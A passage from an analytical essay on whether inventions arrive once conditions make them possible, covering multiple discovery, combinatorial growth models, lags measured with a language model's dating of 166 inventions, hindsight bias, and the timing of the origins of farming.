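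None of the lists can include ripe ideas that nobody had, so the figure of 37 per cent comes from the model, not from observation. Simonton ran into this difficulty when his computer simulations of several versions of the process produced the same mixture of twos, threes and fours but different numbers of unfound ideas. A model that fits the lists well can therefore still be wrong about the most important number, which is how many ripe ideas nobody found.

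Defenders of inevitability have a better reply about discoveries with only one discoverer. Ogburn pointed out that once people know of an invention, they have no occasion to invent it again. Merton called lone discoveries "imminent multiples", because potential co-discoverers drop the work when they hear that somebody else has finished. Kelly cites a 1974 survey of 1,718 American academic researchers, in which 46 per cent said that others had anticipated their work once or twice, and 16 per cent said three times or more. But the survey counted researchers rather than discoveries. Someone who was anticipated on two of twenty problems belongs to the 46 per cent, even if nobody else was close to solving the other eighteen.

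### The same invention, found separately

The economist Jacob Schmookler objected in *Invention and Economic Growth* (1966) that the compilers of such lists often treat different inventions as one because they fit the same general description. The 1922 list credits the principle of hydrostatics to both Archimedes and Simon Stevin, who lived some eighteen centuries apart. It includes Langley among the claimants to the flying machine, although his full-sized machine fell into the Potomac. It also names five discoverers of the conservation of energy, which has become the standard example of multiple discovery. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (2014) quotes the historian Thomas Kuhn's conclusion that the early papers were "not really the simultaneous discovery of energy conservation".

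One can reply that a readiness argument needs only the general description. Newton and Leibniz worked out the calculus by different methods, and John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier computed different orbits for Neptune, but each pair clearly found the same thing. The reply is right, and many of the cases still count as simultaneous, though a general description gives a vaguer date, as with Kelly's light bulb. The nine claims to the telescope run from 1558 to 1609, and if they are all claims to one invention, the evidence dates its ripening only to somewhere around that half-century.

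Citation data can be used to group papers that made the same breakthrough, but this doesn't show that the papers were independent. Li and colleagues count papers as versions of one breakthrough when each draws later citations away from the same earlier paper. By this test, Alan Turing and Alonzo Church are a pair because both drew citations away from Kurt Gödel's 1931 paper. The two 1953 papers on the structure of DNA, one by Watson and Crick and one by Franklin and Gosling, are also a pair. But Watson had seen an X-ray photograph from Franklin's laboratory before he and Crick built their model, so the DNA papers were hardly independent.

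The test can also miss real pairs. It relies on the disruption index, which measures how far later papers cite a work without citing the sources it drew on. Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2025), in *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness*, show that if one of two twin papers cites the other, that single citation can move the index from its maximum to its minimum. They built a measure without this defect and used it to look for twins. Of 80 papers they checked, 34 were independent simultaneous discoveries and 30 were single discoveries that the same authors had published in parts, so counting both groups as multiples would have nearly doubled the true number.

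Discoveries can be independent even when the discoverers have something in common. Darwin and Wallace had both read Thomas Malthus on population before they thought of natural selection, and a book that both had read is the kind of shared condition that the readiness argument relies on. Discoveries are not independent if one discoverer learns the answer from the other, or learns that there is one. Brannigan and Wanner, two critics of Simonton's model, argued that communication shapes the record because each announcement makes a further discovery less likely. Simonton answered that in three collections the effect was very small and in the opposite direction, with one discovery making another slightly more likely. That answers Brannigan and Wanner, but it doesn't establish independence. Rivals picking up hints from each other would produce the same pattern, and so would differences in popularity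 between ideas.

It may be unclear whether two inventions were independent, even when the inventors are alive to be asked. According to *Convergence*, Bell's and Gray's coinciding telephone patent applications led to mutual accusations of espionage, plagiarism, bribery and fraud. If either man did take something from the other, one of the best-known examples of simultaneous invention was only partly independent.

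Inventors can also gain from a rival's work without seeing it. Hearing that a capable person thinks a method is promising gives them much of the help they could get, because it shows them where to look. Such a remark may leave no trace in a notebook or patent file, so historians can seldom rule it out.

Wartime atomic research is a much cleaner case. Kelly describes research by the physicist Spencer Weart on seven teams that tried to harness atomic energy during the Second World War, either as enemies or in secrecy from one another within one country. Six of them independently derived the four-factor formula, which engineers use to determine whether a chain reaction will sustain itself. The Japanese team came close but did not derive it. The case therefore includes the number who tried and failed, which Merton said historians usually lack. Six successes in seven attempts are strong evidence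 that the formula was within reach of any competent group at the time, but these groups had physicists, government money and a war to win. Four of the six then treated the formula as mere theory.

### Combining what exists

The most popular explanation of why separate people invent the same things is that new inventions combine old ones. The biologist Stuart Kauffman uses the term "adjacent possible" for whatever is one step away from what already exists. He devised it to explain the growing diversity of living things, and he and the economist Roger Koppl later applied it to goods. People in the same society have the same existing inventions to combine, and so the same possible next steps.

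Koppl, Kauffman and several co-authors turned this into an equation, which they set out at length in *Explaining Technology* (2023). Let M be the number of distinct types of goods in the economy:

> M(now) = M(before) + P × [α₁ × (single goods) + α₂ × (pairs) + α₃ × (triples) + …]

The brackets count every way of choosing one, two, three or more goods from those that existed before. Each α is the fraction of those choices that are plausible candidates for modification or combination, and P is the probability that a plausible candidate yields a valuable new good in the current period.

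A simplified version that uses only pairs shows how the model behaves. Ten goods make 45 pairs, a hundred make 4,950 and a thousand make 499,500. Suppose that in each period one pair in ten thousand becomes a new good. An economy that starts with ten goods then needs about 1,080 periods to reach twenty. It reaches a hundred after about 1,910 periods and a thousand after about 2,090. The number of goods grows very slowly for most of that time and then very quickly. Koppl and his co-authors take this curve to be the history of economic growth, and so they call the Industrial Revolution "inevitable".

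The economist Arthur Diamond (2026), in *Entrepreneurs Make Leaps*, calls the equation an exercise in curve-fitting, arguing that its designers assume unrealistic fixed values for P and the α's to get the shape they want. The simplified version supports his criticism as it applies to dates. If one pair in twenty thousand succeeds instead of one in ten thousand, the thousandth good arrives after roughly 4,200 periods instead of 2,090. The explosion happens in either case, but its date depends entirely on P and the α's, so the equation fails the test of independent specification unless somebody measures them separately.

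Diamond mainly objects that fixing the values of P and the α's leaves no room for human choice. He argues that they must depend on patents, regulation, the rule of law, funding, and the persistence of inventors and entrepreneurs. Sufficiently bad institutions could reduce them to zero, and then the explosion would never happen. Koppl and his co-authors partly concede this by noting that weak property rights thwarted innovation in medieval China, but they assume favourable institutions as a first approximation. Diamond adds that the equation cannot explain why the Industrial Revolution began in England. This seems right, because the equation does not distinguish between countries with the same number of goods.

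Diamond is less convincing when he turns to individuals. He tells stories of people such as Wilbur Wright, Josiah Wedgwood and Steve Jobs to show that inventors and entrepreneurs make leaps that the adjacent possible does not allow for. Their determination clearly mattered to what they did, but we can't tell from a biography whether somebody else would have done it five or fifty years later. Merton's view of genius fits the same stories about as well. He thought that a great scientist does the work of a considerable number of lesser ones, who between them would eventually have made the same discoveries.

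Combination explains why an invention has to wait for its parts, but it doesn't explain why two people would choose the same parts, a further difficulty that Diamond does not raise. If two inventors each tried a random pair from a thousand goods, they would choose the same pair about once in half a million attempts. Real inventors coincide far more often because they are working on the same few problems, with the same ideas about what might solve them. This is Merton's second condition, attention, which the equation leaves out.

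Multiple discovery is good evidence that inventors depend on shared conditions and that few inventions have needed one irreplaceable person, but it does not identify those conditions. Bell and Gray would have arrived at the telephone at the same time whether the last condition to be met was a component, a theory or a customer. Ogburn admitted that it is hard to describe the cultural conditions fully enough to tell when an invention is due. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* quotes a writer who thinks simultaneous discoveries happen "because the time was ripe", and calls for at least "some kind of frame of reference".

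Simultaneous inventions also don't reliably show when an invention first became possible. Most accounts credit single-wall carbon nanotubes, tiny cylinders of carbon atoms, to two groups in the 1990s, one led by Donald Bethune at IBM and the other by Sumio Iijima at the Japanese company NEC. But *Multiple Discovery* (2026) cites evidence that Russian researchers had already reported the discovery in the 1950s. If so, the two later discoveries show when laboratories had become interested in nanotubes, about forty years after someone could first make them.

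## How long do inventions wait once they are possible?

A wait of forty years, like the one for carbon nanotubes, is the difference between two dates:

> date of arrival = date of readiness + lag

Saying that an invention arrives at its date of readiness plus some lag is consistent with any readiness date before the arrival, because the lag can be chosen to fit. To make this a claim about the world, its user must also state how long lags tend to be.

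The simplest assumption is that once the conditions are in place, success is equally likely at every moment. With yearly steps, as in the version of Crawford's random process above, the chance that the invention is still missing after *t* years was (1 − *h*)^*t*. With very short steps and a rate of *r* per year, it becomes e^(−*rt*). So:

> probability of arrival within *t* years = 1 − e^(−*rt*)

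If *r* is 0.1, the average wait is 10 years. Half of all inventions arrive within seven years, 37 per cent take more than ten, and 5 per cent take more than thirty.

A readiness argument can be tested if it specifies a rate. Suppose a historian holds that everything needed for some device was in place by 1600, and that such devices come at a rate *r* of 0.1 a year. If the device appeared in 1700, the historian must either accept that a wait with a probability of about one in 22,000 occurred or give up the date or the rate. We can't tell from one case which to give up, because a wait of a hundred years is unremarkable if *r* was really 0.01. To estimate *r*, we need the waits for many inventions, measured from readiness dates that were chosen without regard to when the inventions appeared.

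The formula also implies that an invention doesn't become more likely to arrive soon just because it has long been possible. At a constant rate of 0.1 per year, the expected further wait after forty years without success is still ten years. If anything, a long wait is a reason to think *r* is lower than previously supposed, whether the missing invention is a loom or transformative AI. But the rate can change. Like Price's average *m*, it depends on how many people are trying, so it drops to zero if everybody gives up.

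### Dates for 166 inventions

Brian Potter, who writes the newsletter Construction Physics, tried to measure such lags in 2026. For each of 190 major inventions, he asked Claude Opus 4.7, a language model made by Anthropic, when a skilled team with five years and a workshop of the era could have built a working example. He obtained dates for 166.

Potter distinguished two dates for each invention. The "earliest plausible" date is the first at which a competent team might have managed it. The "earliest straightforward" date is the later point at which the materials and knowledge were so readily available that such a team could expect to succeed. The plausible date was within 50 years of the real one for 64 per cent of the inventions, and the straightforward date was within 50 years for 90 per cent. But the average gap was more than 100 years for 30 inventions and more than 1,000 years for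 eight. The gaps shrink after 1900.

Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026) says that most useful technologies seem to come "quite quickly" once they are possible, and presents this as reassuring. It lists the stethoscope, general anaesthesia and reinforced concrete as very far behind their time, meaning they were invented long after they became possible, and canning and the Jacquard loom as quite far behind.

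Historians of technology may consider a fifty-year wait short, but it is too long for precise forecasting. If inventions arrived at a constant rate after their plausible dates, Potter's figure of 64 per cent within fifty years would imply a rate of about 0.02 a year and an average wait of 49 years. Even someone who knew an invention's plausible date exactly could predict only, with 90 per cent confidence, that it would arrive between 2½ and 147 years later. The straightforward date would allow a narrower forecast, because 90 per cent within fifty years implies an average wait of 22 years and a range from about one year to 65.

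A single rate does not fit the long waits, though. The plausible date is the earlier of the two dates, so at least 30 inventions must have waited more than 100 years from it, and at least eight must have waited more than 1,000 years. The table compares these counts with what two simple models imply for 166 inventions.

| Wait from the plausible date | Potter's inventions | One rate (average wait 49 years) | Two rates (92% wait 42 years on average, 8% wait 2,000) |
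|---|---|---|---|
| Over 50 years | 36% | 36% | 36% |
| Over 100 years | at least 30 | 22 | 27 |
| Over 1,000 years | at least 8 | 0 | 8 |

If inventions arrived at one common rate once they were possible, the chance of even a single wait above 1,000 years would be less than one in a million. So the one-rate claim fails this test, assuming that Potter's dates are roughly right. The version with two rates fits well, but it was fitted to the numbers afterwards, and it helps forecasters only if they can tell in advance which inventions belong to the slow 8 per cent.

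The gaps after 1900 probably shrank partly because people became faster at seizing opportunities, since there are far more researchers than there used to be and they hear about new components sooner. But the gaps would shrink even if nobody had become faster. Suppose the average wait has always been 50 years, and the number of inventions that become possible each year grows by 3 per cent annually. Then most of the inventions that arrive in any given year became possible recently, because there are more recent ones, and their average wait is only 20 years.

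Like the lists of multiple discoveries, Potter's list leaves out anything that has been possible for centuries but has not been invented. If a hundred devices became possible in 2000 and the average wait was 50 years, about 41 would exist by 2026. Those 41 would have waited 12 years on average, so someone who looked only at them would think the average wait was about a quarter of its true length.

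The aeroplane's lag again depends on which conditions one counts. Marginal Revolution's summary counts only a sufficiently powerful light engine, which it dates to around 1880. It therefore puts the earliest feasible date for powered flight in the late 1880s, with the Wrights only just behind. But the lightest steam motor of about 1886 was more than three times as heavy for its power as the motor Wright had in mind, and the imagined team would also have had to solve the problem of control. If five years were not enough for both, the readiness date moves into the 1890s and the lag shrinks by half or more. A ten-year error is most of the aeroplane's lag, though it makes little difference to a count of gaps under 50 years.

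### Judging with the answer in hand

Claude knew when each of these inventions appeared. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026), which estimates how much such knowledge inflates a model's forecasting scores, calls a question "leakage-eligible" if it was settled before the model's training data ends, because the model may recall the outcome instead of reasoning towards it. All of Potter's inventions had appeared by then. Claude could not look up the year in which the stethoscope became possible, because no document records it, but it could have started from the real date, 1816, and stepped back to a year that sounded reasonable. Estimates made this way would be too close to the real dates, which would make the lags too short.

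Hindsight can also make estimates of these lags too long, because an invention looks easier once it is known. American law does not allow patents on inventions that would have been obvious to a person with ordinary skill in the field. In *Patently Non-Obvious*, Mandel (2006) tested whether people can judge this after they have seen the invention. He gave participants a short description of a problem and of what was already known. One problem was how to teach baseball pitching without individual coaching, which the inventor had solved by marking finger positions on the ball. Of those who did not know the solution, 24 per cent thought that a solution would be obvious, compared with 76 per cent of those who did. For a fishing lure that had to taste of salt, the figures were 23 and 59 per cent. Warning participants about hindsight did not reduce the effect.

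Lunney and Johnson (2012), in *Not So Obvious After All*, doubt that Mandel's result shows a bias. Mandel had asked one group whether *a* solution was obvious and the other whether *this* solution was, and nobody knows what percentage should have said yes. They ran their own version, in which the problem was to design a cheap toothbrush that would clean as well as floss. The solution seemed obvious to 48 per cent of respondents who had not been shown it and 70 per cent of those who had. When respondents learned only that one of four designs had succeeded, 38 per cent called the right one obvious. That rose to 58 per cent when they also had to write down their own ideas before seeing the designs.

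Lunney and Johnson suggest that people without technical training overestimate how hard a problem is, and that seeing the solution corrects this. Their evidence is weak. The last two groups had about fifty people each, and in the group that gave the 38 per cent, the answers seem to have depended on the order of the designs, since 90 per cent called the first one obvious and 6 per cent the last. They are still right to distinguish a difference in judgement from an error. A historian who knows exactly how Newcomen's engine worked may be a better judge of what a workshop of 1650 could have built than one who does not.

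It is also uncertain how large the effect of hindsight is in general. In the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff's classic 1975 experiment, people who knew the outcome of an event rated it as having been more likely than people who didn't know it. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page in an online record of replications, lists a successful replication with 890 participants in 2021 and two failed ones since. However, the page covers only this experiment, and Lunney and Johnson cite a 1991 review that already included more than 120 studies of hindsight.

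One could try to remove a model's later knowledge by telling it to answer as if it were 1700. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) tested such instructions on facts, word meanings and counterfactual questions, with mixed success. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) improved on them with prompts based on recall. The gains were largest on counterfactual questions, where the later knowledge is only causally related to what the question asks. Readiness questions are of this type, but *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) reports that a pretended cutoff is least reliable on such questions.

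They prefer models that were not trained on the later text. They use Talkie, which was trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English published before 1930. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) compares several such models by how many bits they need to encode each byte of text, where fewer bits mean better prediction. Its own model, TypewriterLM, needs 1.24 bits per byte for text from before its cutoff and 1.60 for later text, as one would expect if its training text did not cover the later world.

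Someone could ask such a model which devices a workshop of its own day could build. The model would have no arrival date to start from, but asking Talkie whether a luggage maker of 1930 could put wheels on a suitcase supplies the idea, which may have been all that was missing. Potter's question also supplies the idea, because his imagined team already knows what it is trying to make. His gaps therefore include the time it took for anyone to think of the invention.

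Potter put his full prompt and Claude's output for each invention online, so anyone can check the reasoning behind a date. A reader may find that Claude dated a material a century too late, but it is harder to notice a condition that Claude never mentioned. Repeating the question would show whether Claude gives the same date twice, not whether the date is right. There is no list of true readiness dates to score the answers against. The best available check is a historian's estimate, and historians, like Claude, know how things turned out.

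### A pen for leather and a mask for surgeons

Potter asked for a working example, but a device can work without being very useful. John Loud patented a ballpoint pen in 1888 that could mark leather but was too coarse for writing letters. László Bíró's pen, which people wanted to write with, came about fifty years later. The dandy horse, the draisine in Crawford's ball bearing example, carried riders from 1817, but it had no pedals and soon went out of fashion.

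The readiness date and the arrival date therefore have to refer to the same thing. If we measure from when someone could have made a working ballpoint to the year of Bíró's pen, the lag includes the decades people spent getting the ink to flow properly. If we measure from when a good writing pen became possible to Loud's pen of 1888, the lag may be negative. Crawford's requirement of a market at a price someone will pay would exclude Loud's pen, but judging whether there was a market is harder than judging whether a ballpoint could work.

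The surgical mask needs only cloth and string, so a Roman workshop could have made one, but a Roman surgeon would have had no reason to wear it. Surgeons began wearing masks in the 1890s, after they had come to believe that germs infect wounds and that droplets from the mouth carry them. If germ theory counts as a condition, the mask appeared a few decades after it became possible, rather than a few millennia.

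Germ theory can legitimately be added to the list of conditions for masks, even though lengthening the list is a familiar way to rescue a readiness argument, because historians can date the theory from medical writings without knowing anything about masks. A condition like "somebody had to see the need" would be as hard to check as Crawford's missing "key insight". The stethoscope also depended on medical knowledge. The first one was a rolled-up sheaf of paper, but listening closely to a chest is of little use to a doctor who cannot connect the sounds with disease in particular organs.

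So some of the long waits in Potter's data may come from inventions whose materials existed well before anyone had a purpose for them. That would be one answer to Marginal Revolution's question about whether late inventions share a pattern, and it would give forecasters something to look for. It doesn't obviously explain reinforced concrete or the Jacquard loom, because builders had always wanted stronger beams and weavers had always wanted an easier way to make patterns.

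### Right about what, wrong about when

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues in *Timing Technology* that people have often correctly predicted which technologies would come but have nearly always been wrong about when. The essay begins with Stewart Brand's 1988 book about MIT's Media Lab. The lab's researchers described much of what became ordinary life over the next few decades, including the pocket computer, yet hardly any of the people who later grew rich from these things appear in the book.

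The smartphone is Gwern's largest example. The company General Magic had almost the same vision around 1989. An investor Gwern quotes expected smartphones to take off in mid-2004, was "disappointed over and over again", and then saw sales soar. We should expect this pattern if the rate is constant. Even if *r* is as high as 0.1 and a company starts on the day its product becomes possible, the product has only a 39 per cent chance of arriving within five years, and few start-ups have money for much longer than that.

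People also often misread why an invention failed. The videophone shown at the New York World's Fair in 1964 did not catch on because early videophones were not good enough, though for decades people said the reason was that nobody wanted to be seen on the telephone. By 2012 Gwern's aunt was making video calls on her iPhone. Pets.com went bankrupt selling pet food online, and a later company, Chewy, earned billions of dollars from the same idea. The satellite telephone network Iridium, however, failed in the 1990s mainly because its owner, Motorola, managed it badly, and it found its market once Motorola was gone. A failed attempt therefore shows that the time was not ripe only if we know that it failed because it lacked something that came later.

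Once someone succeeds, people forget most of the failures. According to Gwern, there were 272 American car companies in 1909, and three came to dominate. The winner's timing looks like insight, but people were trying at nearly every moment, so someone was bound to try at the right one. When an attractive reward keeps people trying, the first success will come soon after the invention becomes possible. The measured lag will then be short, even though nobody could tell when the invention had become possible.

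Inventors tried to develop virtual reality, in which a headset shows the wearer a simulated world, and then stopped. In *This kid wants to reinvent virtual reality* (Mangalindan, 2013), Palmer Luckey, who designed the Oculus Rift headset, says that earlier headsets failed because the technology wasn't ready. Their displays were blurred and slow to respond, and the headsets were uncomfortably bulky and could cost tens of thousands of dollars. Smartphones later made good small screens and motion sensors cheap. Jaron Lanier, who built some of the earlier headsets, also blames the cost of components.

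But Luckey also said, in a remark that *Timing Technology* quotes, that someone could have built the Rift in the second half of 2007 for a few thousand dollars and by the middle of 2008 for about $500. He said, "It's just nobody was paying attention to that." His company raised more than $2.4 million from the public in 2012, so by his account the lag was about four years from the cheaper date. The two statements are compatible. Components held virtual reality back until about 2007, and after that the main obstacle was a lack of attention, which the earlier failures had caused. In the formula, *r* had fallen close to zero just as the conditions were met.

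Luckey is not a neutral witness, because the less technical the obstacle was, the more credit he gets for noticing the opportunity. But his figures are specific enough that anyone with a parts list and 2008 component prices could check whether $500 would have been enough.

Asking experts whether the time is ripe may not help much. Luckey observed that virtual reality researchers were unlikely to publish the conclusion that their field was useless for now and that they should be out of work for twenty years. Experts can also be sincerely wrong about what is holding their field back. The AI researcher Donald Michie, who had described Charles Babbage's mechanical computers as premature, reported in 1970 that most of his colleagues expected human-level AI in 10 to 100 years. He said they largely agreed that hardware was not the main obstacle. Gwern reckons that the hardware of the time fell short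 by a factor of at least a million.

Experts have also been wrong when they thought an invention was not yet possible. Guglielmo Marconi tried to send radio signals across the Atlantic even though radio waves travel in straight lines and the Earth is curved. He succeeded because an electrically charged layer high in the atmosphere, then unknown, bends the waves back down. The condition he needed already existed, but people discovered it only because he made the attempt.

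Gwern therefore recommends that investors stop looking for the right moment and instead retry good ideas that have failed, at growing intervals of 2½, 5, 10 and 20 years. This limits the money lost on a bad idea but lengthens the lag. The third attempt comes after 17½ years and the fourth after 37½, so an idea that becomes feasible in year 18 is not tried again for almost twenty years. Gwern's alternative is to try again whenever the cost of computing has fallen tenfold. This ties each attempt to a measurable condition, but it helps only if the idea needed cheaper computing.

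## Did farming and nomadic herding begin when conditions allowed?

Farming needs little more than seeds and soil, but it appeared long after people began gathering wild cereals. People beside the Sea of Galilee gathered wild wheat and barley about 23,000 years ago, yet archaeologists have found no farming villages much older than about 11,500 years. People in at least seven parts of the world then took up farming independently.

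The archaeologist Robert Braidwood asked, "Why then? Why not earlier?" Watkins (2010), in *New light on Neolithic revolution in south-west Asia*, thinks that most of Braidwood's colleagues have overlooked the question. When Braidwood began work, the best-known theory was V. Gordon Childe's, from 1928. Childe supposed that the Near East dried out at the end of the last ice age, and that people, animals and plants crowded into the remaining oases. In his account, people gradually took control of the other species because they lived so close to them.

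Braidwood took botanists, zoologists and geologists to the hills of northern Iraq. Feagans's *Robert J. Braidwood* recounts that they found the hills had been open oak woodland with enough rain for crops, so no drought there could have driven people into oases. Braidwood also made the sound objection that earlier dry spells had not produced farmers.

Having ruled out climate, Braidwood turned to culture. He and Gordon Willey organised a symposium on the period in July 1960. In the conclusions to the resulting book, published in 1962, they suggested that culture may not have been ready, which Watkins calls a "prescient hunch". The remark doesn't identify anything that people lacked 20,000 years ago and had 11,000 years ago, so the only evidence for it is that nobody farmed earlier.

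Elsewhere Braidwood was more specific, mentioning grinding stones, better stone blades and permanent houses with room for storage, all of which archaeologists can date. He also suggested that people needed time to "settle in" among the local plants and learn their habits before they could live on them. Both suggestions can be checked, but neither explains very well why farming began when it did. The basic tools for processing plants existed at least ten thousand years before farming, and people had lived among wild cereals for far longer than the few thousand years that settling in seems to take.

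### Too many mouths

Lewis Binford criticized Braidwood's explanation in 1968. He accepted Braidwood's objections to Childe's theory, but argued that trends in cultural evolution "require explanation" and that Braidwood had only assumed a human trait that emerged at the right moment. Binford called this vitalism, after the doctrine that living things are alive because they contain a life force.

In Binford's own theory, as Bogucki (1999) describes it in *Early Agricultural Societies*, population growth led people to farm. People on coasts such as the Levant's lived well on fish and other marine food, and their numbers grew. Some had to move inland, perhaps also because the sea was rising, to places with less food. To make up for the shortage, they sowed wild wheat and barley that they had brought from richer places.

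Binford's theory was wrong, at least for the Near East. Archaeologists have found no large ice-age populations living on marine food there, and the earliest farming sites lie in the most productive parts of the Levant rather than at the margins. But excavators could test his theory, unlike Braidwood's hunch, because Binford had predicted where populations would be crowded and where farming would begin.

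In 1977 Mark Cohen extended the idea to the whole world, arguing that population had slowly built up over the ice age until people everywhere had to find more food. Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger (2001), in *Was Agriculture Impossible during the Pleistocene but Mandatory during the Holocene?*, reply that population grows much too fast for this. Let *z* be a population's size as a share of the largest population the land can feed, and let *r* be its yearly growth rate when food is plentiful. If growth slows in proportion as the land fills up, then:

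> years to get from *z*₀ to *z* = (1 / *r*) × ln[ *z*(1 − *z*₀) / (*z*₀(1 − *z*)) ]

A population that starts at 1 per cent of its maximum and has a growth rate of 1 per cent a year reaches 99 per cent of that maximum in about 920 years. When an archaeologist objected that people would first have had to fill all of Asia, Richerson and his co-authors calculated that 10,000 people would fill the whole Old World in about 1,400 years. People with modern abilities existed for some 30,000 years before farming, so on these figures they would have felt population pressure very early and very often.

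Cohen's slow build-up could last 30,000 years from the same 1 per cent start only if *r* were about 0.03 per cent a year, a thirtieth of what Richerson and his co-authors assume. Average growth over the Stone Age may have been that slow. But people can multiply much faster when they have enough to eat, so such slow growth would suggest that hunger, disease or disasters were already holding numbers down. If hunger was the cause, people had a reason to farm long before they did.

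### A climate that would not keep still

Braidwood had turned to culture because his team found no large change of climate at the right time. Cores drilled from the Greenland ice sheet have since revealed one. Each layer of ice preserves oxygen isotopes, which indicate temperature, and calcium, which indicates how dusty the air was. During the last ice age the climate was dry, dusty and extremely unstable. Abrupt warmings and coolings lasted for centuries or a millennium, with spikes of a decade or two on top of them. The present warm period, the Holocene, began about 11,600 years ago, and its climate has been far more stable.

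Richerson and his co-authors argue from this record that farming was impossible during the last ice age and, in the long run, compulsory in the Holocene.

Their argument that farming was impossible in the ice age starts from the losses farmers suffer even in good times. Weather now destroys perhaps 10 per cent of a typical country's crops, and from 10 to 40 per cent in individual Mexican states. In the ice age, the kind of flood or drought that now comes once a century might have come once a decade. Stored grain gets people through a winter but not through several bad years in a row. Foragers can eat other plants when one does badly, and the acorn-eating peoples of California gathered from several species of oak for this reason. Someone who had come to depend on a single promising grass would have starved when it failed.

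Plants also grew less in the last ice age, when the air held about 190 parts per million of carbon dioxide, compared with about 250 at the start of the Holocene. Over this range, plants grow faster with more carbon dioxide. In two climate models, land plants stored 33 and 60 per cent less carbon at the coldest point of the ice age than in the Holocene.

The claim that farming was compulsory rests on competition between groups. Farmers get more food from an acre than foragers do, so they come to outnumber them and can buy out, persuade or drive off their neighbours. They also eat the game and the best wild plants that the neighbours need. Each improvement in land use restarts this process, which Richerson and his co-authors call a competitive ratchet. Farming can spread this way even if nobody wants to be a farmer, as long as some group starts and the groups around it cannot hold out for ever.

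Greenland is far from any early farm, so it matters whether the climate elsewhere was as unstable. Sediment from the Santa Barbara Basin, off California, records swings in water temperature of about 8°C between 60,000 and 18,000 years ago, compared with about 2°C in the Holocene. Cores from the Arabian Sea and pollen from an Italian lake also follow the Greenland pattern. However, Thames & Hudson's summary for students describes the last great cold spell, the Younger Dryas, as less dramatic in south-west Asia than elsewhere. If the other swings were also milder in the Levant, the argument is weakest in the region where farming began earliest.

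### Neither too fast nor too slow

The cleverest part of the paper is a condition that its theory has to meet. If people could develop farming within a few generations, they would have done so during any calm spell in the ice age. If it took them a hundred thousand years, nobody would need the climate to explain why ice-age people had not managed it. So the theory requires that:

> length of a climate swing < time needed to develop farming < time modern people lived in the ice age

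The swings lasted up to about a thousand years. The archaeological record at Jarmo, the early farming village that Braidwood excavated in Iraq, suggests that about 4,000 years was enough to move from simple hunting and gathering to settled farming, and that was a fast case. The period on the right of the inequality is about 30,000 years. The three figures come from different evidence, and they might easily have contradicted the inequality.

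The condition also fits the history of the Natufians, foragers of the Levant who settled in villages and harvested wild cereals during a warm spell that began about 14,500 years ago. The warmth lasted only 1,600 years before the cold Younger Dryas began, and many of them became mobile again. After the cold ended, people in the same region domesticated the same plants. Carbon dioxide rose steadily throughout the Younger Dryas, so if the Natufians gave up their villages because of the climate, the cause was presumably the instability or the cold, not a shortage of carbon dioxide.

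Other archaeologists think the Natufians began to cultivate instead because the Younger Dryas had made wild food scarce. Richerson and his co-authors accept that better evidence from these centuries will be a sharp test of their theory. They note that radiocarbon dates are unusually imprecise around 11,600 years ago, which makes it hard to tell whether the sowing or the warming came first.

Their theory is much better at explaining why farming did not begin earlier than at explaining when it did begin. The table gives their dates, except for the Near East. For that region, Weninger finds in *Niche construction and theory of agricultural origins* that domestication went slowly for a long time and ended in an abrupt switch to farming and herding.

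| Region | Farming, years ago | Years after the Holocene began |
|---|---|---|
| Near East | About 10,200 | 1,400 |
| North China | By 8,500 | 3,100 at most |
| Central Mexico (maize) | About 6,200 | 5,400 |
| Eastern North America | About 6,000 | 5,600 |
| Japan (rice from the mainland) | About 2,500 | 9,100 |
| California and Australia | None before European settlement | More than 11,000 |

Someone in 9000 BC who understood all this and knew that the stable climate would last could have predicted that farming would appear. But they could have predicted when it would appear in any given region only to within about ten thousand years.

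California and Australia are harder to explain. Much of California resembles the Near East ecologically, and maize growers in neighboring deserts used irrigation methods that later worked in California with modest changes. Richerson and his co-authors say that ten thousand years were enough for either farming or "plant-intensive gathering technologies" everywhere except the coldest places. Both regions meet that standard, because Californians relied heavily on acorns by about 2,800 years ago and Australians began using plants intensively about 3,500 years ago. But the paper's title refers to "agriculture", and widening the outcome to include intensive gathering resembles what Kroeber did with Mendel's discovery.

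They could answer that Europeans arrived before Californians had time to take up farming, and that Californians might have been growing crops by the year 4000. Nobody can show otherwise. The claim that farming was compulsory "in the long run" is hard to test because the paper sets no limit on how long a region could go without farming before the claim would be false.

The paper lists several things that may slow a region down, including isolation, small changes of climate, a lack of suitable plants, disease, the time it takes to work out new diets and social rules, and ideology. Such a list could excuse any delay. But the paper also makes the good point that, apart from those that depend on climate, none of these obstacles should have been worse in the ice age than afterwards. So the list may explain the differences between California and Iraq, but not the absence of farming everywhere for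 30,000 years.

A rough calculation supports them. If each of the seven best-understood origins had been equally likely to fall at any time in the last 41,600 years (30,000 years of ice age plus the Holocene), the chance of all seven falling in the Holocene would be about 1 in 7,600. Something must have changed, but as with multiple discovery, the coincidence does not show what it was.

Richerson and his co-authors add a further condition to explain why nobody farmed during the previous warm period, which began about 130,000 years ago. They think it very likely that people of the time were "neither cognitively nor culturally capable" of farming. The tools and other remains from that time are much simpler, which is independent evidence for this view. The explanation still resembles Braidwood's. Some climate records suggest that the earlier warm period was unstable too, while others show ten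 thousand calm years in the middle of it.

### Seeds at Ohalo

The gatherers beside the Sea of Galilee lived at Ohalo II in the middle of the ice age. The lake later covered their camp and preserved it very well. *Origins of Agriculture* (2004), a BBC report, describes 90,000 plant remains, including wild emmer wheat and barley, and calls gathering these seeds humanity's first tentative steps towards farming. Watkins adds that the people lived in brush huts and used the site year-round, and that a heavy stone set in the floor of one hut still had starch on it.

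In 2015, Snir and colleagues argued that the people of Ohalo had sown cereals on a small scale as well as gathered them, because the site contains plants that now grow as weeds in fields, and more of the barley than expected had ears that hold on to their seeds. Watkins mentions another proposal, that cultivation began in the Levant between 15,000 and 13,000 BC, which would also be before the climate first warmed.

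If either is right, "impossible" is too strong, which leaves the weaker claim that ice-age farming couldn't last. Richerson and his co-authors had already focused on lasting farming in 2001, when they wrote that a "successful and durable" origin of farming in the ice age would have left highly visible remains, since farming spreads. A chain of ice-age farming villages would refute them, but a few plots that somebody sowed and then abandoned would not. Archaeologists have dug in the region for a century without finding such a chain.

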